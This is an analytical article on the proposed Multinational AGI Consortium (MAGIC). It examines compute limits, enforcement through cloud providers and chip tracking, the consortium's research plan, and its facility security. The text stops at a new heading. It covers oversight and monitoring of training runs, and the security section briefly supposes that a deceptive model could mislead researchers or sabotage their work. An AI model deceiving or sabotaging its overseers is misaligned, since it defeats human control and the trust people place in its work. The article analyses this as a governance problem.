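# Jason Hausenloy and the MAGIC Proposal for a Multinational AGI Monopoly

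## Jason Hausenloy and the argument for a single AGI developer

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is a proposed treaty organisation that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Member states would forbid everyone else on their territory to train AI models above a set size. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the plan in a short October 2023 paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.

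Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, as Hausenloy and his two co-authors acknowledge. They use the definition from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would leave alone narrow systems, which do one kind of job, such as reading medical scans or spotting fraud. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones surpass them. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) observed in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available.

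Developers train a model by running it over enormous quantities of data and adjusting it a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating point operations (FLOP). It matters here because regulators can measure it and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The MAGIC proposal would draw the line between MAGIC and everybody else at a suggested 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

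### Hausenloy's work

Hausenloy was still at school when the paper came out, but he had already done a fair amount of policy work. He listed his affiliation as UWCSEA East, an international school in Singapore. His United Nations University profile, *Jason Hausenloy*, describes him as a visiting fellow at its Centre for Policy Research, studying a possible international agency for AI and ways to verify and test AI systems. The university now lists him as former personnel. Before that, he had worked with Anthony Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, on the role that third countries such as Singapore and Switzerland might play. He had also worked at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, where he co-led an effort to match the country's AI testing framework to its American counterpart. A 2024 biography from the Foresight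 Institute, a research non-profit, adds an internship at Conjecture, the AI safety company where Miotti was head of governance and strategy. The MAGIC paper also gives a third country a possible role, suggesting Singapore as a neutral site for the facility.

Hausenloy is listed first on that paper, but a note on the first page credits all three authors equally and names Miotti as the corresponding author. Miotti had already presented the idea in a September 2023 article for *Time* magazine, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. The article described a "Multilateral AGI Consortium" with nearly the same content: one secure facility, a ban on AGI development anywhere else, and a global moratorium above a fixed amount of computing power. Miotti supported the proposal by comparing it to the regulation of biology, where governments ban the engineering of lethal pathogens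 or confine it to high-security laboratories, while ordinary drug research continues under a regulator's supervision.

The idea of an exclusive facility goes back even further, to a thought experiment called "The Island," which Hausenloy and Dennis credit to Ian Hogarth, an investor who became chair of the British government's AI taskforce. In it, a highly secure laboratory on an island would build advanced AI, and all other development would become illegal.

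Hausenloy's later writing is mostly about other things. By December 2024 he was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, a paper they revised in June 2025, treated training data as a point of control. They centred on five measures:

- People who publish dangerous material would plant hidden markers in it, called canary tokens, so that developers could find it and leave it out.
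- Developers would filter harmful content from their datasets before training.
- Developers above a size threshold, and the vendors who sell them data, would disclose their datasets to an outside auditor.
- Both would guard those datasets as closely as developers guard finished models.
- Vendors would check who their customers are and report this to the government.

Data is hard to control because it can be copied freely and fits on a hard drive, whereas large-scale computing needs a building full of chips. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* (Thakur and Hausenloy, 2025) examines how models' ability to generate training data may weaken controls on both data and compute. It also explores beneficial uses of such data, such as correcting bias.

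*Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025), published on 14 April, is further from MAGIC in tone. In it, Hausenloy urged Washington to stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. He was concerned more with running AI models than with training them. Newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing while they answer, so a plentiful supply of middling chips would let China serve more users and run more AI agents at once, even if it never built a better model. He called compute one of America's last remaining advantages.

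This doesn't show that Hausenloy changed his position, although the MAGIC paper had described the United States and China championing the project together. MAGIC's members would also use export controls on chips against states that stayed outside, and a person can want a treaty and still want to keep chips from a rival until one exists.

Hausenloy has also written about labour and American politics. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which measures how much remote work AI can automate, lists him among several dozen authors, with the Center for AI Safety as his affiliation. The British magazine UnHerd has published his "The AI tribes vying for power" (April 2025, listed under *Jason Hausenloy*) and "Has AI caused the jobs recession?" (undated, listed under *Jason Hausenloy and Nicholas Kruus*). A more recent profile, Foresight Institute's *Jason Hausenloy*, describes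 him as "thinking about US AI policy" and includes international governance among his past subjects. The latest dated piece among these writings is from October 2025. He does not appear to have said anything more in public about MAGIC, for or against.

Miotti later argued for a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti* describes ControlAI, the non-profit he founded, as calling for a prohibition on superintelligent AI.

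### Why test during training?

The argument for MAGIC starts from an objection to the many AI regulation proposals in which auditors examine a system after it is built. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They point out that regulators of biological weapons do not wait for somebody to make one. They therefore argue that overseers must monitor training runs as they happen and be able to abort them at signs of dangerous capabilities.

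This claim combines several worries, which are not equally well supported. The simplest, which requires no exotic assumptions about AI, is that a model can be copied. A trained model is a file, and Hausenloy and Dennis describe how easily it can cross borders and how easily anyone who holds it can remove its safeguards. If auditors arrive only at the end of the training run, the model they are worried about already exists, and somebody may already have stolen it.

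The more speculative worry is that a system could become dangerous partway through training, before its makers notice. The MAGIC paper mentions this in half a sentence and offers no experiment to support it. Hausenloy and Dennis come closer to evidence when they point out that abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly as models grew, and that nobody understands a model's internal workings well enough to predict them. This makes surprises likely, but it doesn't show that a half-trained model could do harm on its own.

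The tests themselves are also weak. Evaluators mostly prompt a model and see what it does, which can reveal an ability but cannot prove that the model lacks one. Hausenloy and Dennis give the example of Stable Diffusion, a model built to generate images. Months after its release, outside researchers adapted it to produce music by converting sounds into pictures.

This last point is awkward for the argument, though. If an ability can stay hidden for months after release, a monitor watching the training run would probably have missed it too, because monitors inside MAGIC would have much the same instruments as auditors outside it. Bad tests are a stronger reason to build a different kind of system, or to build nothing for now, than to run the same tests earlier. The MAGIC proposal partly accounts for this, since it calls for the consortium to develop new designs that are safe from the start.

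### The tragedy of the commons

The heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These developers could halt training themselves, so Hausenloy and Dennis asked, "If they are so worried, why don't they stop?" Some observers suspected that the warnings were marketing or an attempt to influence regulation. Hausenloy and Dennis thought that explanation was incomplete, partly because independent academics had voiced the same fears.

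They answer with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared pasture or fishery because each gains by taking a little more. The commons here is society's capacity to benefit from AI without disaster. Institutions adapt to new technology at a limited speed, and every developer that pushes ahead uses up some of that capacity. A developer that slows down alone falls behind while its competitors carry on, so "unilateral restraint is futile".

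Hausenloy and Dennis give no formula, but the textbook one makes the logic easier to check. Suppose pushing ahead is worth *b* to a developer and does damage *c*, spread evenly over *n* parties, including the developer. The developer bears only *c/n*, so it goes ahead whenever *b* is greater than *c/n*, even if *c* is far larger than *b*.

This fits harms such as disinformation or lost jobs, but it fits extinction badly because the developer would suffer that loss in full. Its decision then depends on how much risk it thinks it is adding. Let *L* be what it would lose in a catastrophe and *e* the amount by which its own work raises the probability of one. It goes ahead whenever *b* is greater than *eL*, and if rivals are going to run the risk anyway, *e* looks small. The extinction version of the tragedy therefore depends on what developers believe about one another. A trustworthy report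 that the rivals had stopped would remove much of a developer's justification for continuing.

"Futile" also seems too strong for the industry of 2023. Hausenloy and Dennis themselves counted a handful of leading laboratories, which relied on three big American cloud companies. If one of the leaders had stopped, progress would probably have slowed, and a few firms can reach an agreement more easily than thousands of fishermen. Miotti's companion paper to MAGIC, *Taking control* (2023), lists the small number of capable companies as one of the conditions that favour regulation.

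The commons argument does support a rule that binds every developer at once. Hausenloy and Dennis drew this conclusion in September 2023, when they called for binding oversight of all developers. They based their recommendations on the work of Elinor Ostrom, the Nobel laureate who studied how communities manage shared resources. Her eight steps include defining the shared good, letting people help write the rules they will live under, monitoring, sanctions and several levels of authority. For AI, Hausenloy and Dennis wanted national governments to impose the sanctions and the United Nations to issue guidelines, which they called "a decentralized enforcement model suited to AI".

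In the same paper, they had considered an exclusive world laboratory and granted that it would reduce risk further, but doubted that it would work, for practical and political reasons. A month later, both co-authored the MAGIC paper. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because the MAGIC paper sets political feasibility aside and presents the consortium as one possible scenario. But they had proposed two different remedies within weeks on the basis of the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone is not enough to justify a monopoly.

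### From oversight to monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues make the decisive step in two sentences. They write that intervening before a system is finished requires centralised, tightly controlled and constant oversight, and conclude that development must move into one centralised facility and all other development must stop. The argument is missing a step between the need for a central overseer and the need for a sole developer.

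The argument still needs a premise that rules out licensing. Several companies could each hold a licence to train frontier models, with inspectors on site who can see the run and have the legal power to halt it. That would provide oversight during training without a monopoly. Parts of such a system appear in other proposals. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would make cloud companies verify who is renting large amounts of computing power, report high-risk customers and refuse some of them, all of which can happen before training starts. The data measures that Hausenloy proposed in 2024 would also take effect before training, and would apply to many developers. A footnote in the MAGIC paper sets out two thresholds. Training above the higher one would be illegal by default. Runs that reached only the lower one would go ahead under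 closer monitoring, stricter reporting and regular audits by national authorities. Hausenloy and his co-authors therefore accept that states can supervise other people's training runs, at least the less dangerous ones.

None of these schemes provides constant oversight. Checking customers shows who has the chips but very little about what the model is learning. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded in 2024 that once a developer has its computing power, the technology to monitor its use reliably does not yet exist. This favours MAGIC, because an organisation that owns the machines can inspect them without an outsider's permission. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that so few firms build frontier systems that legal oversight of their work is fairly easy and needs no great expansion of the state.

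The better argument for a single developer is that licensed companies would still compete, so each would want to train up to the limit of its licence and would have reasons to hide worrying results from the inspector. Miotti bases much of the *Time* article on this point, arguing that MAGIC could take adequate safety measures because it would face no competitive pressure. A single developer would also improve security, because every extra laboratory is another place from which a model can leak. Evaluators were scarce too. By Hausenloy and Dennis's count, only a few dozen leading experts were carrying out model evaluations in 2023, and continuously monitoring several laboratories would have left few for each.

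The strength of these reasons depends on what the licences allow. If regulators capped every company's training runs at the same level and could enforce the cap, companies would have little reason to race for raw scale, though they would still compete to get more out of the same compute. The paper also loosens its own requirement for a single developer. It concedes that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Such a network under one treaty body would be fairly similar to a group of licensed companies under one inspectorate. The remaining differences are who owns the laboratories and whether they profit from going faster, so the case for a monopoly has to rest on those. The paper asserts that these differences matter enough, but does not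 compare the two arrangements.

Unlike licensing, a monopoly also leaves no comparable developer to check it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends the opposite structure for frontier AI, with several partly independent centres of control that watch one another, each with its own means of pressure. The weakness of that design, which Hausenloy and Dennis had identified three years earlier, is that an agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind developers outside it, and nobody can slow those developers down.

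The argument from dangerous training supports a moratorium without exceptions at least as directly as it supports MAGIC. If nobody trained such systems, the race would end just as well, and the world would be spared the risk of the consortium's own training runs. Hausenloy and his co-authors answer that MAGIC would start from existing capabilities, expand only when it had proved its systems safe, and share the benefits with its members, which gives states a reason to join. This is a reason for having a laboratory as well as a ban. But the ban is what stops the race, and it would have to hold whether the number of permitted developers was ten, one or none.

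## How the moratorium on other developers would work

Each signatory would outlaw training runs above a set amount of compute and require companies that rent out computing power to refuse them. The signatories would monitor one another, track advanced chips, and cut off supplies to states that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. Hausenloy and colleagues describe these measures in about a page and leave the legislation to others, though *Taking control* fills some of the gaps.

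### The limit and its tiers

The suggested limit is 10^24 FLOP per training run. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out the adjustments.

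Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That run would be just under the limit and therefore legal. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the limit. The developer would exceed the limit after about 2.4 trillion tokens without any change in the model's size or design, so an enforcer would need a running count of the operations.

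The limit was well below the compute already used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had released seven months before the MAGIC paper. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of estimates, puts that compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 21 times the limit. *Taking control* describes 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT", which is imprecise because paying ChatGPT users already had GPT-4. The moratorium applies to training, so OpenAI could presumably have kept selling GPT-4, but no company could have trained another model like it.

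A low compute limit leaves a margin for better methods, which keep making models more capable with the same compute. *Taking control* gives this reason but states the trade-off backwards. It warns that a limit set too low could let somebody develop AGI outside MAGIC and that one set too high would delay harmless work, but a higher limit lets developers use more compute.

Both papers set a second threshold below the ban. The MAGIC paper calls the two thresholds the "Frontier Threshold" and the "Horizon Threshold". *Taking control* calls them the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, which divide AI development into unaffected, regulated and prohibited work. Its rules for the regulated tier are much stricter than the MAGIC paper's. Monitoring and audits would not be enough, and a developer would first have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably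 low. *Taking control* concedes that experts do not know how to show this. Read literally, the requirement would block all work in the regulated tier until they do. Neither paper gives a figure for the lower threshold, so nobody can tell how much work would fall into that tier.

*Taking control* credits Miotti and Akash Wasil, both then at ControlAI, with equal contributions. The current version, dated 30 September 2025, lists Miotti as sole author. Its advice is for the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, so the later date does not make the argument new.

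### Why compute?

Hausenloy and colleagues chose to cap compute mainly because every kind of AI needs it, so the cap would still apply if developers changed their data or algorithms. Chips are also easier to detect than data or algorithms, and regulators can use compute as a stand-in for capability, which they cannot measure directly.

The last reason has weakened since 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one capability scale. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap about equal to a year's progress at the frontier. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's.

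Epoch AI adds that OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, once its experiments are included. This points to a gap in the moratorium. Because it limits each run separately, a company could carry out thousands of experiments, each under the limit, and use them to find better methods.

Data may matter more than the MAGIC paper assumed. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. Their runs went no higher than 10^19 FLOP and their tests were fairly easy, so the result may not hold at the frontier. If it does, the moratorium would not restrict the larger source of progress. Hausenloy later proposed controls on data too, but they would be harder to enforce. Compute is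 a rough measure, but it is still the better basis for a treaty because governments can't take a more precise one.

### Who would count the operations?

Cloud providers would enforce most of the moratorium by blocking any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues say this would require no additional monitoring within a country, because providers already track the size of runs for business reasons and to enforce their terms of service.

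Companies that rent out computing power could help enforce the moratorium. A provider knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have run. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and the provider could cut the customer off at that point.

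Billing records don't show whether a customer's chips were training one large model, training fifty small ones, or answering questions from the public. If cloud providers stopped every customer who reached the ceiling, they would block a lot of legal work. To tell the cases apart, they would have to look at what the chips were doing.

A customer could also rent 500 chips from each of two providers and train one model across both sites. Slow connections between the sites would make this less efficient, but neither provider would see a run above the limit unless someone combined their records. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest in a footnote that data centres could disclose large runs to an international auditor, which would itself be a new monitoring mechanism.

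Privately owned clusters are a bigger problem, because the developer doesn't need an outside provider. xAI trained Grok-3 on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could pass the MAGIC limit in about seven hours. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, a run at the MAGIC limit would take up the whole site for about nine minutes, which an owner could easily hide among its other work.

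*Taking control* accepts that a government would need to monitor advanced AI development. It proposes that developers register large projects in a government database and that officials monitor data centres directly. The government would also hold a drill every few months, such as having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also want new checks, with AI companies regularly disclosing how they divide their compute between research, serving customers and other uses, and an independent auditor verifying the figures. The claim that existing records are enough therefore holds, at best, for customers who rent from a single provider and don't try to hide anything.

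Signatories would also have to verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors might visit data centres or test finished models. Testing finished models is an odd fallback, given the proposal's initial objection to tests after training. Visits are more promising, but they would miss any data centres unknown to the inspectors.

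### Tracking chips and withholding them

A chip directory would help inspectors find undeclared data centres. In 2023 most commercial buyers could get H100s, and nobody tracked where the chips went. If the signatories recorded each advanced chip and its owner, inspectors could compare the number of chips at declared sites with the number that manufacturers had sold. A large shortfall would suggest a hidden data centre.

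The lower the compute limit, the more complete the directory must be. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute to train a state-of-the-art model. Many more could get a thousand chips for a month, which is enough for a run at 10^24 FLOP. The number of developers training models far above the limit has also grown. Epoch AI lists a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco at roughly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and has projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The directory would have to track holdings of hundreds of chips across thousands of owners.

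Export controls would apply to states outside the treaty and to members that breach it. They would cover chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment, since a state that could buy the equipment could eventually produce its own chips.

The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells to other companies that assemble the computers.

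MPR News' *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

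This is good evidence that smuggling happens even when one powerful government enforces the rules and one company dominates the supply. It reveals little about the scale of smuggling, and it doesn't show that MAGIC's rules would fail in the same way. Nvidia lost track of its chips after selling them, which a directory is supposed to prevent. But someone would also need the legal right to enter a data centre like Megaspeed's and count the chips.

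Export controls are less useful against remote access, because no chip has to enter the developer's country. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. MAGIC's rule for cloud providers would cover these sites only if all three countries signed and enforced it.

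A low limit also makes any chip smuggling more serious. A few thousand smuggled chips would let a state complete several training runs above 10^24 FLOP each month, even though they would not let it match the largest American data centres.

### Lowering the limit

Hausenloy and colleagues expected better algorithms to let developers do more with less compute. They therefore proposed that MAGIC lower the limit over time, but acknowledged that a compute limit may eventually become unworkable.

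Ho and colleagues estimated how fast this is happening. In their model, capability *C* depends on training compute *F* and on a term *b* for the quality of the algorithms:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

They found *k*, the return to extra compute, by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. It averaged 0.168. Each year, *b* rose by 0.297 among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold.

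GPT-4's training used 21 times as much compute as the limit allows. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a developer could legally match GPT-4 after about 20 months. If MAGIC left the limit unchanged, capability at that level of compute would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 at the unrestricted frontier, so the moratorium would slow progress by a little under half.

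To hold capability constant, MAGIC would have to divide the limit by six every year, or by 216 over three years. The table also shows how long a single server with eight H100s would take to reach each limit.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after three years (FLOP) | Time to reach it on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 10 years |
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 | 17 days |
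| 50-fold | 8 × 10^18 | 42 minutes |

By October 2026, three years after the MAGIC paper, the limit would be 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP on the central estimate. That is about a twentieth of 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* describes as roughly the scale of GPT-3, a model from 2020. A developer could train a model with 7 billion parameters on no more than 110 billion tokens. When Epoch AI counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, almost half were available to download, and most of the downloadable ones had taken between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train. Training such models would have been legal under the original limit but would be illegal under the lowered one.

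A limit on training compute would be hard to reconcile with the promise to leave narrow AI alone. The number of operations used in training does not distinguish a medical model from a chatbot, so a hospital or university that trained a large enough model would break the law. MAGIC could exempt narrow systems, but officials would then have to examine what each developer was building.

The moratorium might still allow developers to adapt existing models, which makes up much of their ordinary work. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. However, the MAGIC paper does not say whether the computation used to train the original model also counts toward the limit. If it does, companies could adapt almost no existing models. Otherwise, a developer could build a powerful model in stages that each stay under the limit.

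The limit might not have to fall so fast. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements to algorithms help a lot in large runs but little in small ones. Patel and Han's results fit this. If their two gains multiply, efficiency at small scale improved about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The limit after three years would then be nearer 10^23 FLOP, which an inspectorate would have a much better chance of enforcing.

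The moratorium would probably also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers outside MAGIC could no longer test ideas in large runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

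Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. It is a bigger problem for a treaty with a limit near the frontier than for MAGIC, because 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested.

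An alternative is to limit something closer to capability. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms reduce the loss directly, so regulators would not have to keep adjusting the limit to allow for them. But loss does not reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Regulators also can't estimate loss by counting chips, so they would need the developer they were trying to stop to cooperate by giving them access to the model.

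## How the consortium would work inside, and who would control it

While the moratorium held everyone else back, MAGIC's researchers would look for a different way of building AI. They could not build anything more capable until they found one.

### The research sequence

Hausenloy and colleagues put the work in this order:

1. Researchers experiment with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant roughly GPT-4's level.
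2. They rebuild that level of ability in designs that people can interpret and whose limits they know in advance.
3. If they prove the new systems safe, they slowly make them more capable.
4. If they cannot, they stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

Companies usually train a larger model first and then patch the faults they find. Safer designs take longer to develop and do less than a model with more compute and a direct internet connection, a disadvantage the paper calls a "safety tax". The less safe system would win customers in open competition, so Hausenloy and his co-authors think safer designs need protection from rivals.

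Much depends on the word "proven". Engineers can already prove some systems safe. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, that this takes a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate, which is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For an electricity grid, the certificate could be a quantity *V* that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the grid's stable state, positive everywhere nearby, and always falling as time passes. If such a *V* exists, the grid must return to its stable state after a small disturbance, so engineers don't have to simulate every case.

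A specification can also limit the risk that a system adds:

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ *ε*

Someone has to define harm, choose *ε* and model everything the system might affect. That is a large but finite task for a grid controller, but for a general-purpose system that talks to millions of people, it would include modelling those people.

A strict reading of the stopping rule would probably halt MAGIC at the second step, leaving the world with a moratorium and a research institute. But *Taking control* says researchers and world leaders would need "compelling affirmative evidence", which is less than proof. MAGIC would try to quantify the risk, as nuclear regulators do when they cap the extra cancer risk from a reactor. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no such records exist for AI systems more capable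 than any yet built.

Waiting would also be risky, because as algorithms improved, developers outside MAGIC could build more capable AI without exceeding the compute limit. MAGIC could therefore safely wait only as long as the moratorium remained effective.

### Two safer designs and what became of them

The MAGIC paper names its two candidate designs in a footnote. One is Cognitive Emulation, which would imitate the steps of human reasoning so that people could predict what the system can and cannot do. It was the main research programme of Conjecture, Miotti's employer. The company began forming the idea in 2022 and planned to break a mental task into building blocks and combine them into a general-purpose system.

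The other is the "Open Agency model", which separates a system's model of the world from the planning and acting that rely on it. The paper gives no source for it, and two designs had similar names. Eric Drexler, at Oxford, argued for "open agencies", in which people guide AI systems that plan and carry out parts of a task, instead of relying on one opaque agent. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, drafted a more ambitious version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The footnote seems closer to his version, which relied on an explicit mathematical model of the world.

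Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack "substantial empirical evidence" for safer designs and claim only that such designs appear possible in theory. They add that humans are human-level systems and have not caused human extinction. This argument leaves out much of what restrains people. A person can't make ten thousand copies of themselves and depends on others for food and shelter. A system that reasoned like a person would have neither restraint unless its builders added a substitute.

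Neither design has since produced the missing evidence. Conjecture was "all in" on Cognitive Emulation at the start of 2024, turned to a different product in 2025 and wound down in 2026, when its chief executive, Connor Leahy, joined ControlAI. In *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Buteau attributes the change to funding constraints and commercial competition. That fits the claim that competition puts safer designs at a disadvantage, but a company can also run short of money because its idea isn't working.

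Leahy also accepted a limitation of Conjecture's approach. According to Buteau, the company aimed for a system that did what its user asked within known bounds, which is easier than building one that reliably refuses harmful requests. Someone could also make the system dangerous by removing those bounds or running it in a loop as an autonomous agent. If MAGIC built such a system, its safety would depend heavily on who gave the instructions.

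Dalrymple's design lasted longer, in altered form. In March 2024 Dalrymple noted that a new programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely replaced it. The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

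ARIA reserved £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning, but cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed anyway. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that the money went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's first application is cybersecurity.

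AI agents may make proofs far easier to produce, which would help MAGIC with the second step of the research sequence. But the agents writing the proofs are the same opaque models that MAGIC would replace, and the tools mostly check the software and control systems that agents produce rather than the agents themselves.

One way to make an AI system easier to understand is to get the same ability from a smaller black box, which leaves less of the system unexplained. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such a method leaked, a developer could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. A leaked method that made training 21 times more efficient would let any company legally build a model as capable as GPT-4 under the moratorium. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. As a result, developers working legally below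 the limit might not get safety methods that could have improved their own models.

### Guarding the facility

MAGIC's security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. Its sensitive computers would use specialised encrypted hardware and have no connection to outside networks. Patrols, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and each would see only part of the project. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses barring them from similar AI projects after they left.

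Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. Such relations can also make a country a convenient route between the two. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that American officials investigated over the possible diversion of chips to China, operated in Singapore.

The paper also says that researchers would not all have to move to one site, because they can work remotely. Remote work is hard to combine with computers that have no outside connection. The same problem affects a "compute bank", an optional extra that would let outsiders use MAGIC's computing power remotely.

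The fallback, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, would give thieves more targets. If each of nine laboratories independently had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17%. The network could limit the damage from a leak by keeping different work at each site, but the laboratories would then learn less from one another.

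Hausenloy and his co-authors cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. They say that the military kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the public learned of it in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union had known for years. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British delegation, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed them information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

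The Manhattan Project kept its secret from most people, but not from the Soviet Union, the state best placed to use it. The Americans had relied on British vetting of Fuchs, who had belonged to the German Communist Party. MAGIC would face a similar problem, because it would have to rely on vetting by many governments, some of them rivals, or repeat all the vetting itself. A stolen model would also be easier to use than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union needed years of industrial work to produce plutonium, whereas a thief with suitable chips could start running a model almost at once.

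MAGIC would have one security advantage over Los Alamos, because the file containing a large model is enormous and an isolated site could make it very hard to carry out. However, a scientist could still leave knowing how the model was trained.

These precautions mainly stop people from taking a model out of the isolated site, and do less to protect against a model that behaves dangerously inside it. Researchers would still read the model's answers and perhaps run its code, so a deceptive model could mislead them or sabotage their work.

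Strict secrecy could also hide dangerous AI development. *Taking control* recommends legal protection for whistleblowers who report it, but neither paper explains whom a MAGIC scientist could warn without risking prison.

### Sharing the benefits

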